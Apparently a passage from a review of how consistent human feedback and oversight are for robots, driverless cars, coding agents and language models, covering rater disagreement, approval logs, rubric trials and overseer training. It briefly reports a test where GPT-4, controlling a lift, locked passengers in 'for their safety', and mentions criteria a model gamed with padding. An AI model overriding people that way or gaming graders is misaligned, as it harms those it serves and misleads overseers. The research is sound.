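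*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined part of Anthropic-HH, a popular dataset in which each question has a chosen answer and a rejected one. It identified six sources of unreliable feedback, some in the raters and some in the data. In one of them, raters agree about what an answer contains but disagree about how serious the content is. Similarly, two robot operators may agree that a kerb is 12 centimetres high but disagree about whether that is too high.

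Raters also disagree because they lack a "both are bad" option. Those who dislike both answers have to pick one more or less at random. If this happens with a tenth of the pairs and two raters agree on all the others, they will match on only half of the bad pairs, so their overall agreement will be 95%. Adding the option would raise that figure, which raters could not do by taking more care. Some questions also depend on context that the rater doesn't have. Two people who recommend different restaurants to a stranger may both be right, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes inconsistent labels as especially common in subjective tasks of this kind.

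### Repeating the question to the same person

A developer who shows some pairs to the same rater twice, and to another rater as well, can estimate how much of the disagreement is random. Suppose, with invented figures, that each rater repeats her own choice 90% of the time, but two raters agree with each other only 70% of the time. If a rater departs from her usual choice with probability e on each occasion, her two answers match when she departs both times or neither time:

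repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At 90%, e is about 5%. If both raters had the same underlying preferences, they would also agree with each other 90% of the time. The shortfall implies that on some share d of the pairs they have opposite preferences, and agree only when one of them slips:

agreement between raters = 0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.7

This gives d = 0.25, so the two raters consistently disagree on a quarter of the pairs, and random slips account for the rest of their disagreement. More careful rating could reduce the slips but not the consistent disagreements, which need either a common rule or a decision to respect both views.

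The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair and that raters don't remember their earlier answers. But people slip more on close calls, and someone who recognizes a pair may repeat her old choice to seem consistent, which can make measured repeat agreement too high. Remote operators would be even more likely to remember a striking case, such as a robot wedged under a lorry.

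### How random labels flatten a preference

The usual reward model assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and A's probability rises towards 100% as its lead in score grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

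Suppose answer A is always better than B, but 25% of the labels have been flipped at random. Then 75% of the labels favour A, and the model learns that preference rate. The score gap that gives 75% is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or about 1.10. Without the flips, all the labels would favour A, and training would keep widening the gap until something else limited it.

For a pair on which people would really choose A with probability p, the learned probability is 0.25 + 0.5p:

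| True preference for A | Learned preference | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 75% | No limit | 1.10 |

A still scores higher than B in every row, but the reward model no longer distinguishes well between a slight preference and an overwhelming one. This affects the language model, which developers commonly reward for high scores and penalize for departing from its original behaviour. If the reward and penalty have equal weight and two answers were equally likely at the start, the trained model gives each answer about as often as the reward model predicts that people prefer it. In the last row, it would write the worse answer a quarter of the time, although nobody truly preferred it.

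Collecting more labels doesn't stop random flips from pulling the measured preference toward 50%, because the share of flipped labels stays the same. More labels do make it easier to tell which answer is ahead, but when a quarter are flipped, a close comparison takes about four times as many labels as it would with none flipped. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the true preference. But labels alone can't show whether 25% of them are random mistakes or a quarter of people sincerely prefer answer B. If the developer "corrects" sincere disagreement as though it were error, the model will ignore a real minority.

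Flipped labels do more damage when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Suppose a fifth of the questions concern medicine, and raters without medical training choose the worse answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. On the other questions they err about 16% of the time, so the overall error rate is still 25%. The model learns to rank the worse answer higher on medical questions, and more labels from the same raters would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

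The same arithmetic applies to a robot's feedback profile. If a crossing is always safe but the robot's overseers stop 25% of attempts at random, the robot will learn that a quarter of its attempts end in an override. At the costs in the earlier driving simulation, each supervised crossing would then cost 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5. Crossing unsupervised would cost nothing, but the overseers would probably never allow it. If they wrongly stopped 60% of attempts because the crossing looked frightening on camera, each supervised crossing would cost 7.

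### What approvals of software agents reveal

Software agents produce more requests than people can answer one by one. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. If each agent asked one question an hour and each answer took 15 seconds, 125 people would have to work without a pause to keep up. At that scale, most actions have to go ahead without a new human decision, and the permissions people grant in advance matter as much as their individual answers.

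A programmer who tells a coding agent not to ask again about some action has moved it from approval first to a higher level of autonomy. This also changes what her later approval rate means. Suppose a new user gets 100 requests, of which 80 are routine, such as reading a file, and 20 are risky, such as deleting one. She approves all the routine requests and 15 of the risky ones:

| | Routine requests | Risky requests | Approval rate |
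|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 80, all approved | 20, of which 15 approved | 95% |
| Same user, routine actions allowed in advance | None | 20, of which 15 approved | 75% |

An overseer's approval rate can fall by 20 points even though she judges every action as she did before. An analyst might wrongly conclude that experience had made her stricter.

Interruption counts can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose she later allows every action in advance, then watches the agent and stops it when necessary. In every 100 actions, the agent still attempts five that she would have refused, and she stops three of them in time. Her interruptions rise from zero to three, so she seems to be supervising more actively, but the number of unwanted actions that get through also rises, from zero to two.

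Approval rates are difficult to compare between programmers with different permission settings. A programmer who approves 75% of requests may be more lenient than one who approves 95%, depending on which actions each has already allowed to run without a request. A programmer's silence is also as ambiguous as that of someone supervising a robot, since it may mean that they accepted the action or that they weren't watching. Approval logs are more useful if they also record the actions that ran without a request, the settings in force at the time, and whether anyone had the agent's window open.

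### Separating people, cases and systems

Permission settings are one of many ways in which overseers end up judging different cases. The same thing happens in a robot fleet if people work different shifts. Suppose two operators follow the same rule, refusing 5% of crossing requests by day and 25% at night, when the cameras see less:

| | Requests at night | Refusals by day | Refusals at night | Refusals overall |
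|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 75% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Second operator | 30% | 5% | 25% | 11% |

The first operator refuses nearly twice as often, although the two would give the same answer to any request. If the company looked only at overall refusal rates, it might send him for retraining and teach him to approve crossings he should refuse.

Comparing day with day and night with night solves that problem only if nothing else differs. If the company also runs its older robots at night, the 25% could be a response to the dark, to the old software or to both. An analyst would need some new robots at night and some old ones by day to separate the two causes. In the override data from the prototype, both drivers at least had the same kind of car.

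Some fleets already assign requests in a way that allows a fairer comparison. Waymo sends the next request to any available agent with the right certificate, so among equally qualified agents on the same shift, chance should largely determine who gets which request. Over several hundred requests of one type, their cases should be about equally difficult. If one agent says yes to 90% of 400 such requests and another says yes to 84% of 400, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The company could reasonably infer that the two apply different standards, without paying anyone to answer a request twice.

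The company still wouldn't know which standard was better, and equal approval rates wouldn't prove that two agents agree. If both approve 90% of requests, one may refuse wherever there is a high kerb and the other wherever there is heavy traffic. They could disagree on up to 20% of the same requests, and the company would find this out only by giving some requests to both.

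## Trials of shared feedback criteria

Operators may disagree because nobody has told them what to look for, and the obvious remedy is to give them written criteria. Basich and colleagues suggested standardized criteria but did not test them, and nobody seems to have run a trial with operators of robots or vehicles since. The evidence comes from people who judged office workers, social media posts, grant proposals, surgeons' knots and answers from language models.

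### Building a rule and keeping it

A driverless car stuck behind a parked van asks a remote operator for permission to cross the centre line, pass the van and return to its lane. The company's first written rule is "approve if something blocks the lane and the way is clear". Two operators can follow this rule and still disagree if only one expects the van's driver back any minute, or if one takes "clear" to mean 50 metres and the other 200.

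A better rule specifies what operators should check. Suppose the car needs 8 seconds to pass the van and the company wants a margin of 3 seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 30 mph covers about 150 metres in those 11 seconds. Under the second version of the rule, the operator approves if the van has stood still for a minute with nobody at the wheel and the camera shows at least 150 metres of empty road. She refuses if she can't see that far.

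Worked cases then show operators where the limits are. They might see a van on a long straight road (approve), followed by the same van 90 metres before the top of a hill (refuse). A written list alone may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports that some search-dog handlers needed more than written benchmarks for each level of performance, and suggests letting raters discuss examples.

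In a joint scoring session, each operator answers the same 20 recorded requests alone, then they compare answers and a trainer explains the agreed answers. *Teaching raters to see*, a guide for people who assess medical trainees, divides a rater's work into recognizing what matters, interpreting it and turning it into a rating. This division helps a trainer find out why two operators disagreed. If one operator never noticed a cyclist behind a van, she needs practice or a better camera view. If both saw the cyclist but disagreed about whether there was room, the rule needs a sentence about cyclists.

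The company can keep some recorded requests as test items and mix them, unmarked, into ordinary work. Driving suits this better than most fields because the recording continues after the operator answers. Even if she refused the request, the company can see whether the oncoming lane stayed empty for the next 11 seconds.

Scores on test items are more useful if operators also record which part of the rule decided each answer. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that people who label data usually don't do this, so nobody can later trace a label to a guideline. With that record, the company might find that its operators agree about the 150 metres but not about whether a van's driver is coming back. The company also needs a fair number of test items, because if two operators agree on 36 out of 40, their true agreement rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

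People's standards also shift after training. Before starting work on *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated psychiatric ratings, clinicians had to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between patients. They then attended weekly calibration sessions to keep their standards from drifting.

Finally, someone has to revise the rule and date each version. Suppose the company raises the distance from 150 to 200 metres after a near miss. Approvals given under the old rule are now out of date, and a competence-aware system that pools them with newer answers will learn an approval rate that matches neither rule. The system should store the version of the rule with every feedback signal.

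### What detailed rules add

The clearest test of written criteria is an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
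|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than personal judgement did. Telling people to apply a standard helped only when the standard was detailed enough to use. The company's first centre-line rule is about as informative as the short definition, so it would probably do little to improve agreement.

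Röttger and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and a detailed rule can still be a bad one. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used written criteria to choose the better of two answers from a language model. They were right 92.0% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61.0% with criteria written by an AI model. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context tended to increase agreement between AI and human graders, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it, according to a summary in Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026).

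Past decisions can replace some rules. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) recruited 95 people to judge comments on behalf of five groups, such as the members of a gaming forum. Some worked from written rules. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined their decision. Binding precedents raised agreement with the group's own recorded decisions by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups, with no significant change in the fifth.

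The same participants also gave their own final answers after reading the past cases. In the four groups that had gained, these answers were not detectably more accurate than answers based on rules. People evidently recognized the relevant cases but didn't always follow them. In the fifth group, examples helped but binding precedents didn't. A company could have its operators pick the past centre-line requests that most resemble the new one and let the software derive the answer. It would be wise to let operators refuse a request even if the software approves it, since the past cases may not account for a new hazard, such as a child running into the road.

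### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have for decades studied joint scoring sessions, called frame-of-reference training, mostly with people who rate employees. A trainer explains each quality with examples of good and bad work. The trainees then rate a practice case, compare their scores and hear why experts scored it as they did.

A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt estimated that rater training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies and lowered the estimate to 0.50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters,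 compared with about 80% for a gain of 0.83.

Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to experts' scores. If the experts underrate a robot, successful training will teach everyone else to underrate it too. Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others, with the largest gain in how accurately raters ranked people on each quality. An overseer who correctly ranks ten crossings from safest to most dangerous can still set the cutoff for approval too high or too low.

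Rosales Sánchez and colleagues ran trials with 85 students and 42 employees. Frame-of-reference training, combined with lessons on what good performance involves, improved participants' knowledge. But the group whose ratings of task performance came closest to the experts' had also learned about common biases and practised observing. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so the comparison is rough.

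Shorter training can also work. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues had 75 professors of public health score brief descriptions of grant proposals, some after watching a training video of about 11 minutes. The video increased agreement, accuracy and the time people spent reading the criteria, even among experienced reviewers. This is encouraging for a company with little time to train its staff, though full proposals are harder to score.

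Other results are less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged trainees' stitches and knots. Training had no significant effect, but a trial with about 23 people per group would miss an effect size of 0.50 more often than it detected one. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, physicians had training and a manual that its developers had tested and revised, yet their agreement on the main question was only fair.

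Feedback on individual answers may add less than expected. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomized trial with real grant reviewers in which personal reports produced no more agreement on scores than a general report did. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial in which journal reviewers found more errors after studying a self-taught package, but the improvement didn't seem to last. A single training session before an operator's first shift is therefore unlikely to be enough.

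### Cases nobody foresaw

No rule covers every case. A police officer might stop the oncoming traffic and wave the car past the van. The operator's camera would then show a line of stationary vehicles 40 metres ahead, and the 150-metre rule would wrongly require the operator to refuse.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. Passengers mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their safety.

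A study by He and colleagues compares the rules given to AI systems to laws, which stay workable because agencies clarify them, courts follow precedents and some rules take priority over others. The study tested two remedies modeled on these legal practices, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of AI interpreters more consistent, and so did telling the interpreters how to read the rules. The study measured only consistency, so the panel may have agreed on some bad readings.

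A list of criteria can also grow as new mistakes appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes software that adds criteria while a language model is still training. Some of the new criteria covered ways of gaming the original list, such as including unnecessary detail.

A practical solution for an operator with a car waiting is a rule for requests that the other rules don't cover. She could leave the car where it is and pass the request to a senior colleague, whose decision becomes a precedent for all operators the next day. If 2% of requests need this and each takes three extra minutes, it adds an average of 3.6 seconds per request. All the operators would then respond in the same way to a situation nobody had planned for, such as one involving a police officer.

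### Standards that move with the cases

People can come to apply written criteria differently even though the text stays the same. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's work. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model made this mistake, they wanted to pass answers if most items were proper nouns.

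Shankar and colleagues doubt that a few more hours would have settled the participants' criteria, because the participants were adjusting them to the model's behaviour, and new behaviour would prompt new adjustments. Trying to stay consistent can also distort grades. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, although the output didn't seem bad.

Criteria sometimes drift because people learn from applying them. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring patients by blood loss added age to the criteria after noticing that the same loss is more serious for a child. People using *iRULER* (2026), a tool for giving feedback on writing, found logical flaws in their criteria when they applied them to real text. A company that didn't let its criteria change after the first day would miss such improvements.

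But drift can also lower a standard. If cars keep asking to pass vans with only 130 metres in view, and nothing bad happens, operators may start to read "150 metres" as "about 150". To prevent this, the people who write the rule should revise it freely on a first batch of cases, then freeze the text and change it only on set dates. After each change, operators should answer some old requests again.

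A company can also measure drift in its operators' judgment by repeating old cases. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had scientists rate the same research idea in two waves, so any change in its score had to come from the scientists. Operators could answer a fixed set of recorded requests every few months. Suppose approvals of new requests rise from 70% to 80%, while approvals of the fixed set rise from 70% to 76%. About six points of the increase come from more lenient operators, and about four from better requests. This assumes the operators don't remember the fixed set.

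### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The 150-metre rule is based on the mistaken assumption that oncoming traffic travels at 30 mph. At 50 mph, an oncoming vehicle covers 150 metres in less than 7 seconds, but the car needs 8 seconds to pass the van. An operator who follows the rule on a 50 mph road may therefore approve a manoeuvre that ends in a collision.

Suppose operators without a rule each get 10% of requests wrong, independently of one another. With the rule, they accidentally depart from it only 1% of the time, but 8% of requests come from fast roads where the rule gives the wrong answer.

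| | No rule | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| An operator is wrong | 10% | 8.8% |
| Two operators agree | 82% | 98% |
| A second operator disagrees with a wrong answer | 90% | 11% |

With the rule, agreement between operators rises by 16 points, but errors hardly fall. The most worrying result is in the last row. A second opinion would have exposed nine in ten mistakes before the rule, but it now exposes about one in nine, because the two operators tend to make the same mistakes.

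Han and Kim found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy in an experiment with five AI judges. They broke scoring criteria into small clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite them. As a control, they made the same kind of edits to other clauses. The judges' agreement on a set of news summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.65, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also handles scales with several points. After the control edits, it was 0.57. So the method found the right clauses to clarify, but the judges came no closer to human experts. Their correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, with a plausible range of −0.037 to 0.021.

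The edits had no clear effect on either measure on two other datasets, of medical conversations and ordinary chat. The experts' ratings are also only a stand-in for the truth. Still, the result on news summaries is good evidence that clearer wording can make judges agree without making them more accurate.

That doesn't always happen, since Sattler and colleagues' video improved both, but a company can't infer one from the other. It needs test items whose answers come from what happened on the road, not from the rule. It should also ask a few reviewers whether an approval was safe without showing them the rule, because reviewers who only check compliance will miss the same fast roads as everyone else.

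### AI graders as enforcers

Senior staff can audit only a sample of answers, but an AI model could compare every recorded answer with the written rule without tiring. On many tasks, AI models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested this on students' answers to tasks about judging information online. Replacing one of the human raters with an AI model raised agreement within the group on 91 of 103 criteria. That figure is generous, because a criterion counted if agreement rose in at least one case, and the study tried several combinations of model, prompt and replaced rater. If 20 unrelated combinations each had only a 10% chance of raising agreement, about 88% of criteria would still have passed. (Real combinations are related, so this shows the direction of the bias and not its size.)

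In ADAPTS, a senior clinician who had not seen the earlier ratings re-rated recordings with large discrepancies. The AI model's scores differed from hers by a total of 22 points, compared with 26 for the original human ratings. The gap is small and depends on one expert's ratings.

Comparing AI graders with several experts can mislead in a different way. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support agreed with a kappa of only 0.40 on whether an answer endorsed the user's view. AI graders scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the two experts' average across the study's three measures. The paper warns that these scores don't show that the models outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the target easier to match.

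AI graders are also not fully consistent. Han and Kim found that some of their judges gave different scores when they repeated the same task. The three Anthropic judges agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, although the groups also differed in model size. Related models may therefore agree partly because they share tendencies.

The greatest danger is that an AI grader enforces the rule's mistakes. If an experienced operator refuses a crossing on a 50 mph road, a grader that applies the 150-metre rule will mark her answer wrong, and after a few such marks she may start to approve these crossings. An AI grader should therefore send mismatches to a person who can change the rule, and its marks shouldn't count against an operator until that person has reviewed them.

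### One standard, or a record of disagreement

Some disagreements remain even when all the raters understand the criteria. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had detailed criteria and a 90-minute calibration session. Their intraclass correlations still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities, all below 0.40, the usual upper limit of "poor" agreement.

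Raters agreed least on whether a response was clear about an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 and reserved high marks for those that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist's scores averaged 2.1 and the second's averaged 3.8, so a model trained on the midpoint would learn a standard that neither holds.

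Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects values and that better criteria can't remove it. Their interviews support the first claim. The second is less certain, because the study had no group without calibration and the criteria don't seem to have specified whether a response must identify itself as an AI. Specifying this would probably have brought the psychiatrists' scores together. But whoever wrote the rule would have been choosing between two defensible views, and the scores would no longer show the disagreement.

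People who favour one standard accept that it involves a choice. Röttger and colleagues set out the reasons for having one. A company that has to apply a policy needs labels that follow it. Disagreement then signals that someone has misread the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Outsiders can also read the chosen belief and object to it, because it is written down. A fleet of driverless cars has a further reason, since other drivers need to be able to predict what the cars will do.

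Those who favour recording disagreement see it as part of what they are measuring. They argue that an average or a majority vote hides minority views, which may be those of the people a decision affects most. Jafari and colleagues hold that each psychiatrist's ratings express a coherent way of practising medicine, and that training methods should learn from the differences. *Guidelines*, on observing medical trainees, similarly says that an assessor's personal criteria aren't necessarily unhelpful if they rest on good evidence.

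Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach, representing the range of opinion or applying one policy, better in general. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between them, because the resulting data does neither.

A car behind a van can't wait while operators debate what it should do, so the company needs a single standard. It can still record dissent. An operator could follow the rule but tick a box to show that she disagrees, and briefly explain why. If she writes that ambulances often come round that bend, she has local knowledge and the rule should change. If she thinks that getting a passenger to lunch on time never justifies making an oncoming driver brake, the company has to decide openly how to weigh its customers against other road users. Modelling each operator separately would also preserve the disagreement, but written reasons are more useful than a record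 of how often each operator refuses.

An operator's ratings won't all reflect her settled views. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied physicians who applied written criteria to AI responses, and found that 81.8% of the variation remained after accounting for the physicians and the criteria. No physician had judged the same case twice, so the analysis couldn't separate lasting differences of opinion from one-off mistakes. The company should therefore give the same operator some of the disputed requests again before it treats her disagreement as settled.

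### The same rule for different machines

A fleet may include vehicles that differ in size and skill. Suppose a driverless lorry needs 15 seconds to pass the van, compared with the car's 8. With the same 3-second margin, the empty road each of them needs is:

| Vehicle | Oncoming traffic at 30 mph | Oncoming traffic at 50 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 148 m | 246 m |
| Lorry | 241 m | 402 m |

An operator who can see 200 metres ahead on a 30 mph road should approve the car and refuse the lorry, but under the 150-metre rule she would approve both. A third version of the rule fixes this and the problem with fast roads. It requires the oncoming lane to stay empty for as long as the particular vehicle needs, plus 3 seconds. Few operators could work that out in their heads, so the software should mark the distance on the camera image.

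Operators who follow this rule will refuse lorries more often than cars, but this doesn't make their feedback inconsistent across systems. To check that operators apply the rule evenly, the company has to compare their answers about the same type of vehicle, or compare how much spare time they allowed.

Language models raise the same problem, but it is harder to measure. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a criterion such as "factual accuracy" means something different for a model that is mostly correct than for a weaker one, and that its meaning can shift as a model improves in training, though it acknowledges that this still needs testing. Jafari and colleagues found some evidence that agreement depends on the system. When their psychiatrists rated clarity about an AI's limits, their scores were 0.92 points from the average for GPT-5's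 responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's.

A high agreement score for cars is therefore weak evidence about lorries, so the company needs test items for each type of vehicle and has to review them after software updates. If a new version of the car's software can pass the van in 6 seconds, the distance it needs on a 30 mph road drops to about 120 metres, and operators should now approve some requests they had learned to refuse.

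## Trials of training overseers before deployment

Training before deployment teaches overseers what a system can and can't do. It is meant to correct mistakes that better wording can't, such as when an operator knows the rule for passing a parked van but refuses a safe request because she wrongly thinks the car brakes late. Basich and colleagues proposed this training but didn't test it. The existing trials involve simpler work, such as judging blurred photographs with an AI model's advice. They show that people can learn when a system fails, but provide very little evidence on whether trained people agree with one another.

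### Why a shared picture leads to matching answers

Two operators might oversee a delivery robot that can climb kerbs of up to 12 centimetres, with one believing that the limit is 15 centimetres and the other that it is 8. They would disagree only about kerbs between 8 and 15 centimetres, so if a fifth of requests involved such kerbs, they would disagree on a fifth of requests. If both learned the true limit, they would agree and their answers would be right. If a trainer taught both that the limit was 8 centimetres, they would also agree, but they would wrongly refuse kerbs between 8 and 12 centimetres.

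Training operators on how a robot performs can't settle their disagreements about acceptable risk. Two operators may both know that the robot tips over on 3% of its attempts at 11-centimetre kerbs, and one may accept that while the other doesn't. They need a shared criterion, such as a maximum failure rate.

Research on human teams links similar mental models to better performance, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022). The same review finds it unclear how such models form when some team members are AI systems, or how to measure them.

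### What trainees do

The simplest way to train overseers is to have them watch the system work. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports that people who won more often in a game with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning may have taught them more. The study also argues that people need to analyse how a system behaves, because understanding the underlying technology isn't enough. A lecture on neural networks would probably do little to prepare someone to operate a robot.

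Trainees can also practise on chosen cases. They answer a request, see what happened, and try to work out what the failures have in common. Alternatively, a trainer gives them the pattern as a rule, such as "refuse wet metal ramps".

A simulator session has trainees use these methods in conditions close to a normal shift, with a queue and a time limit. Waymo's replays of recorded events are an example. If every trainee gets the same recordings, the company can also measure how often trainees agree, at almost no extra cost.

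### Teaching people when to rely on a model

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had crowd workers answer questions with an AI model's help. The workers first solved selected examples and described where the model was strong or weak. The model was artificial, so the researchers could check these descriptions against the truth. Only half of the workers gave accurate descriptions, and those workers then did significantly better at the task.

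If a company hired two people at random from that group, the chance that both had an accurate picture would be about one in four. But the trial doesn't prove that learning the right lesson caused the better performance, since people who spot patterns quickly may also be better at answering questions.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software, rather than trainees, to find groups of cases in which people rely on the AI model too much or too little. A language model describes each group. The software then searches for cases for which the description is wrong and prompts the language model for a better one. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in various weather. After the software found a similar image of a busy city street, later versions specified that the highway was uncongested.

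Participants in the main trial judged whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. The AI model supplied an answer, a box around any light it had detected, and a confidence score. Everyone received a card showing the average accuracy of the model and of people. Trained participants then worked through ten lessons. In each, they judged a photograph, learned whether they and the model were right, and saw the rule for that group of photographs along with more examples. They repeated any lesson they got wrong. Each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 photographs.

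| Condition | Accuracy | Used the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | – |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Lessons with examples but no rules | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| Lessons with examples and rules | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% |

The model alone scored 79.0%. Full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with no lessons, which was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Trained participants also took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

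Mozannar and colleagues suggest that practice alone can't explain the improvement, because the lessons without rules didn't produce a significant gain. This evidence is weak. The two kinds of lesson differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily account for the gap. The rules also weren't the only difference between the lessons, which used groups of photographs found by different algorithms.

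A second trial used multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Training had no effect on accuracy, which was 74.4% after lessons and 75.0% without them. People alone scored only 52.8%, so relying on the model was usually sensible. Its explanations also often included statements of uncertainty, which the researchers think already helped people decide when to doubt it.

### Which failures people can learn

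*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how the pattern of a system's mistakes affects what people learn. Online workers played a game in which an AI system labelled objects as defective or sound. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. A worker could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. At those payoffs, accepting a label is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 20%.

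The system's mistakes followed a hidden pattern, and workers had to discover it from the results. One worker's system was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, later on small blue ones, and only after about 45 rounds on small circles of any colour. An overseer learning this way would know only part of the pattern for most of that time, and a colleague might know a different part.

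Workers did better when the pattern was simple and when the objects had fewer visible features. They also learned well when the system made mistakes only inside the pattern, and the share who chose the better option rose towards 100%. But in a version where the system was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, only about half of the workers chose the better option, and they hardly improved.

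These shares give a rough idea of how often workers agree. If 90% of workers choose the better of two options, two random workers agree 82% of the time, but if only 50% do, they agree half the time, which is no better than chance. The estimate for the irregular pattern assumes that workers split about evenly in every round. An ordinary group might do worse, since Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam.

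The payoffs may explain some of the confusion. Outside the irregular pattern, accepting a label earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers who refused lost almost nothing. But a street robot's failures are probably irregular too. If it slips on wet leaves only when a wheel is worn, an operator who has studied the leaves but can't see the wheel will find the slips hard to predict.

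### Accuracy, reliance and agreement

The traffic-light trial measured accuracy and reliance, and the sorting game measured money earned and the share of workers who chose well. Neither study reports how often two trainees gave the same answer to the same case.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two trainees agree. If each judges 82.6% of the same photographs correctly, they could agree on anywhere from 65% to 100% of them. They would agree on about 71% if their mistakes were independent, compared with about 65% for two untrained people who are each 77.2% accurate. Real mistakes aren't independent, because some photographs are harder than others.

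Evidence also suggests that people who take the same course don't always come away with the same understanding. The NASA pilots described earlier rated their own awareness very differently after the same training. Sterz and colleagues reviewed work on oversight more broadly and concluded that the benefits of training overseers seem inconsistent.

The trials also differ from work in a control room. Participants used what they had learned within the same session, and they judged advice instead of stopping a moving machine. GPT-3.5 answered one question at a time, while a programmer supervising several coding agents has to judge long sequences of actions, most of which she hasn't seen. The trials don't show whether teaching her which subjects a model is weak in would help.

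### When an update makes the lessons wrong

A company can train its operators to understand a robot accurately, then change the robot's behavior with a software update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same sorting game to study the effect of such updates. Workers played 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

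For some workers, the update removed mistakes without adding any, and their scores improved. A system that had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, might now be wrong only about small ones. For other workers, the updated system was better overall but got some cases wrong that it used to get right. These workers did worse than those whose system never improved, because they had to relearn the pattern of its mistakes.

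The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

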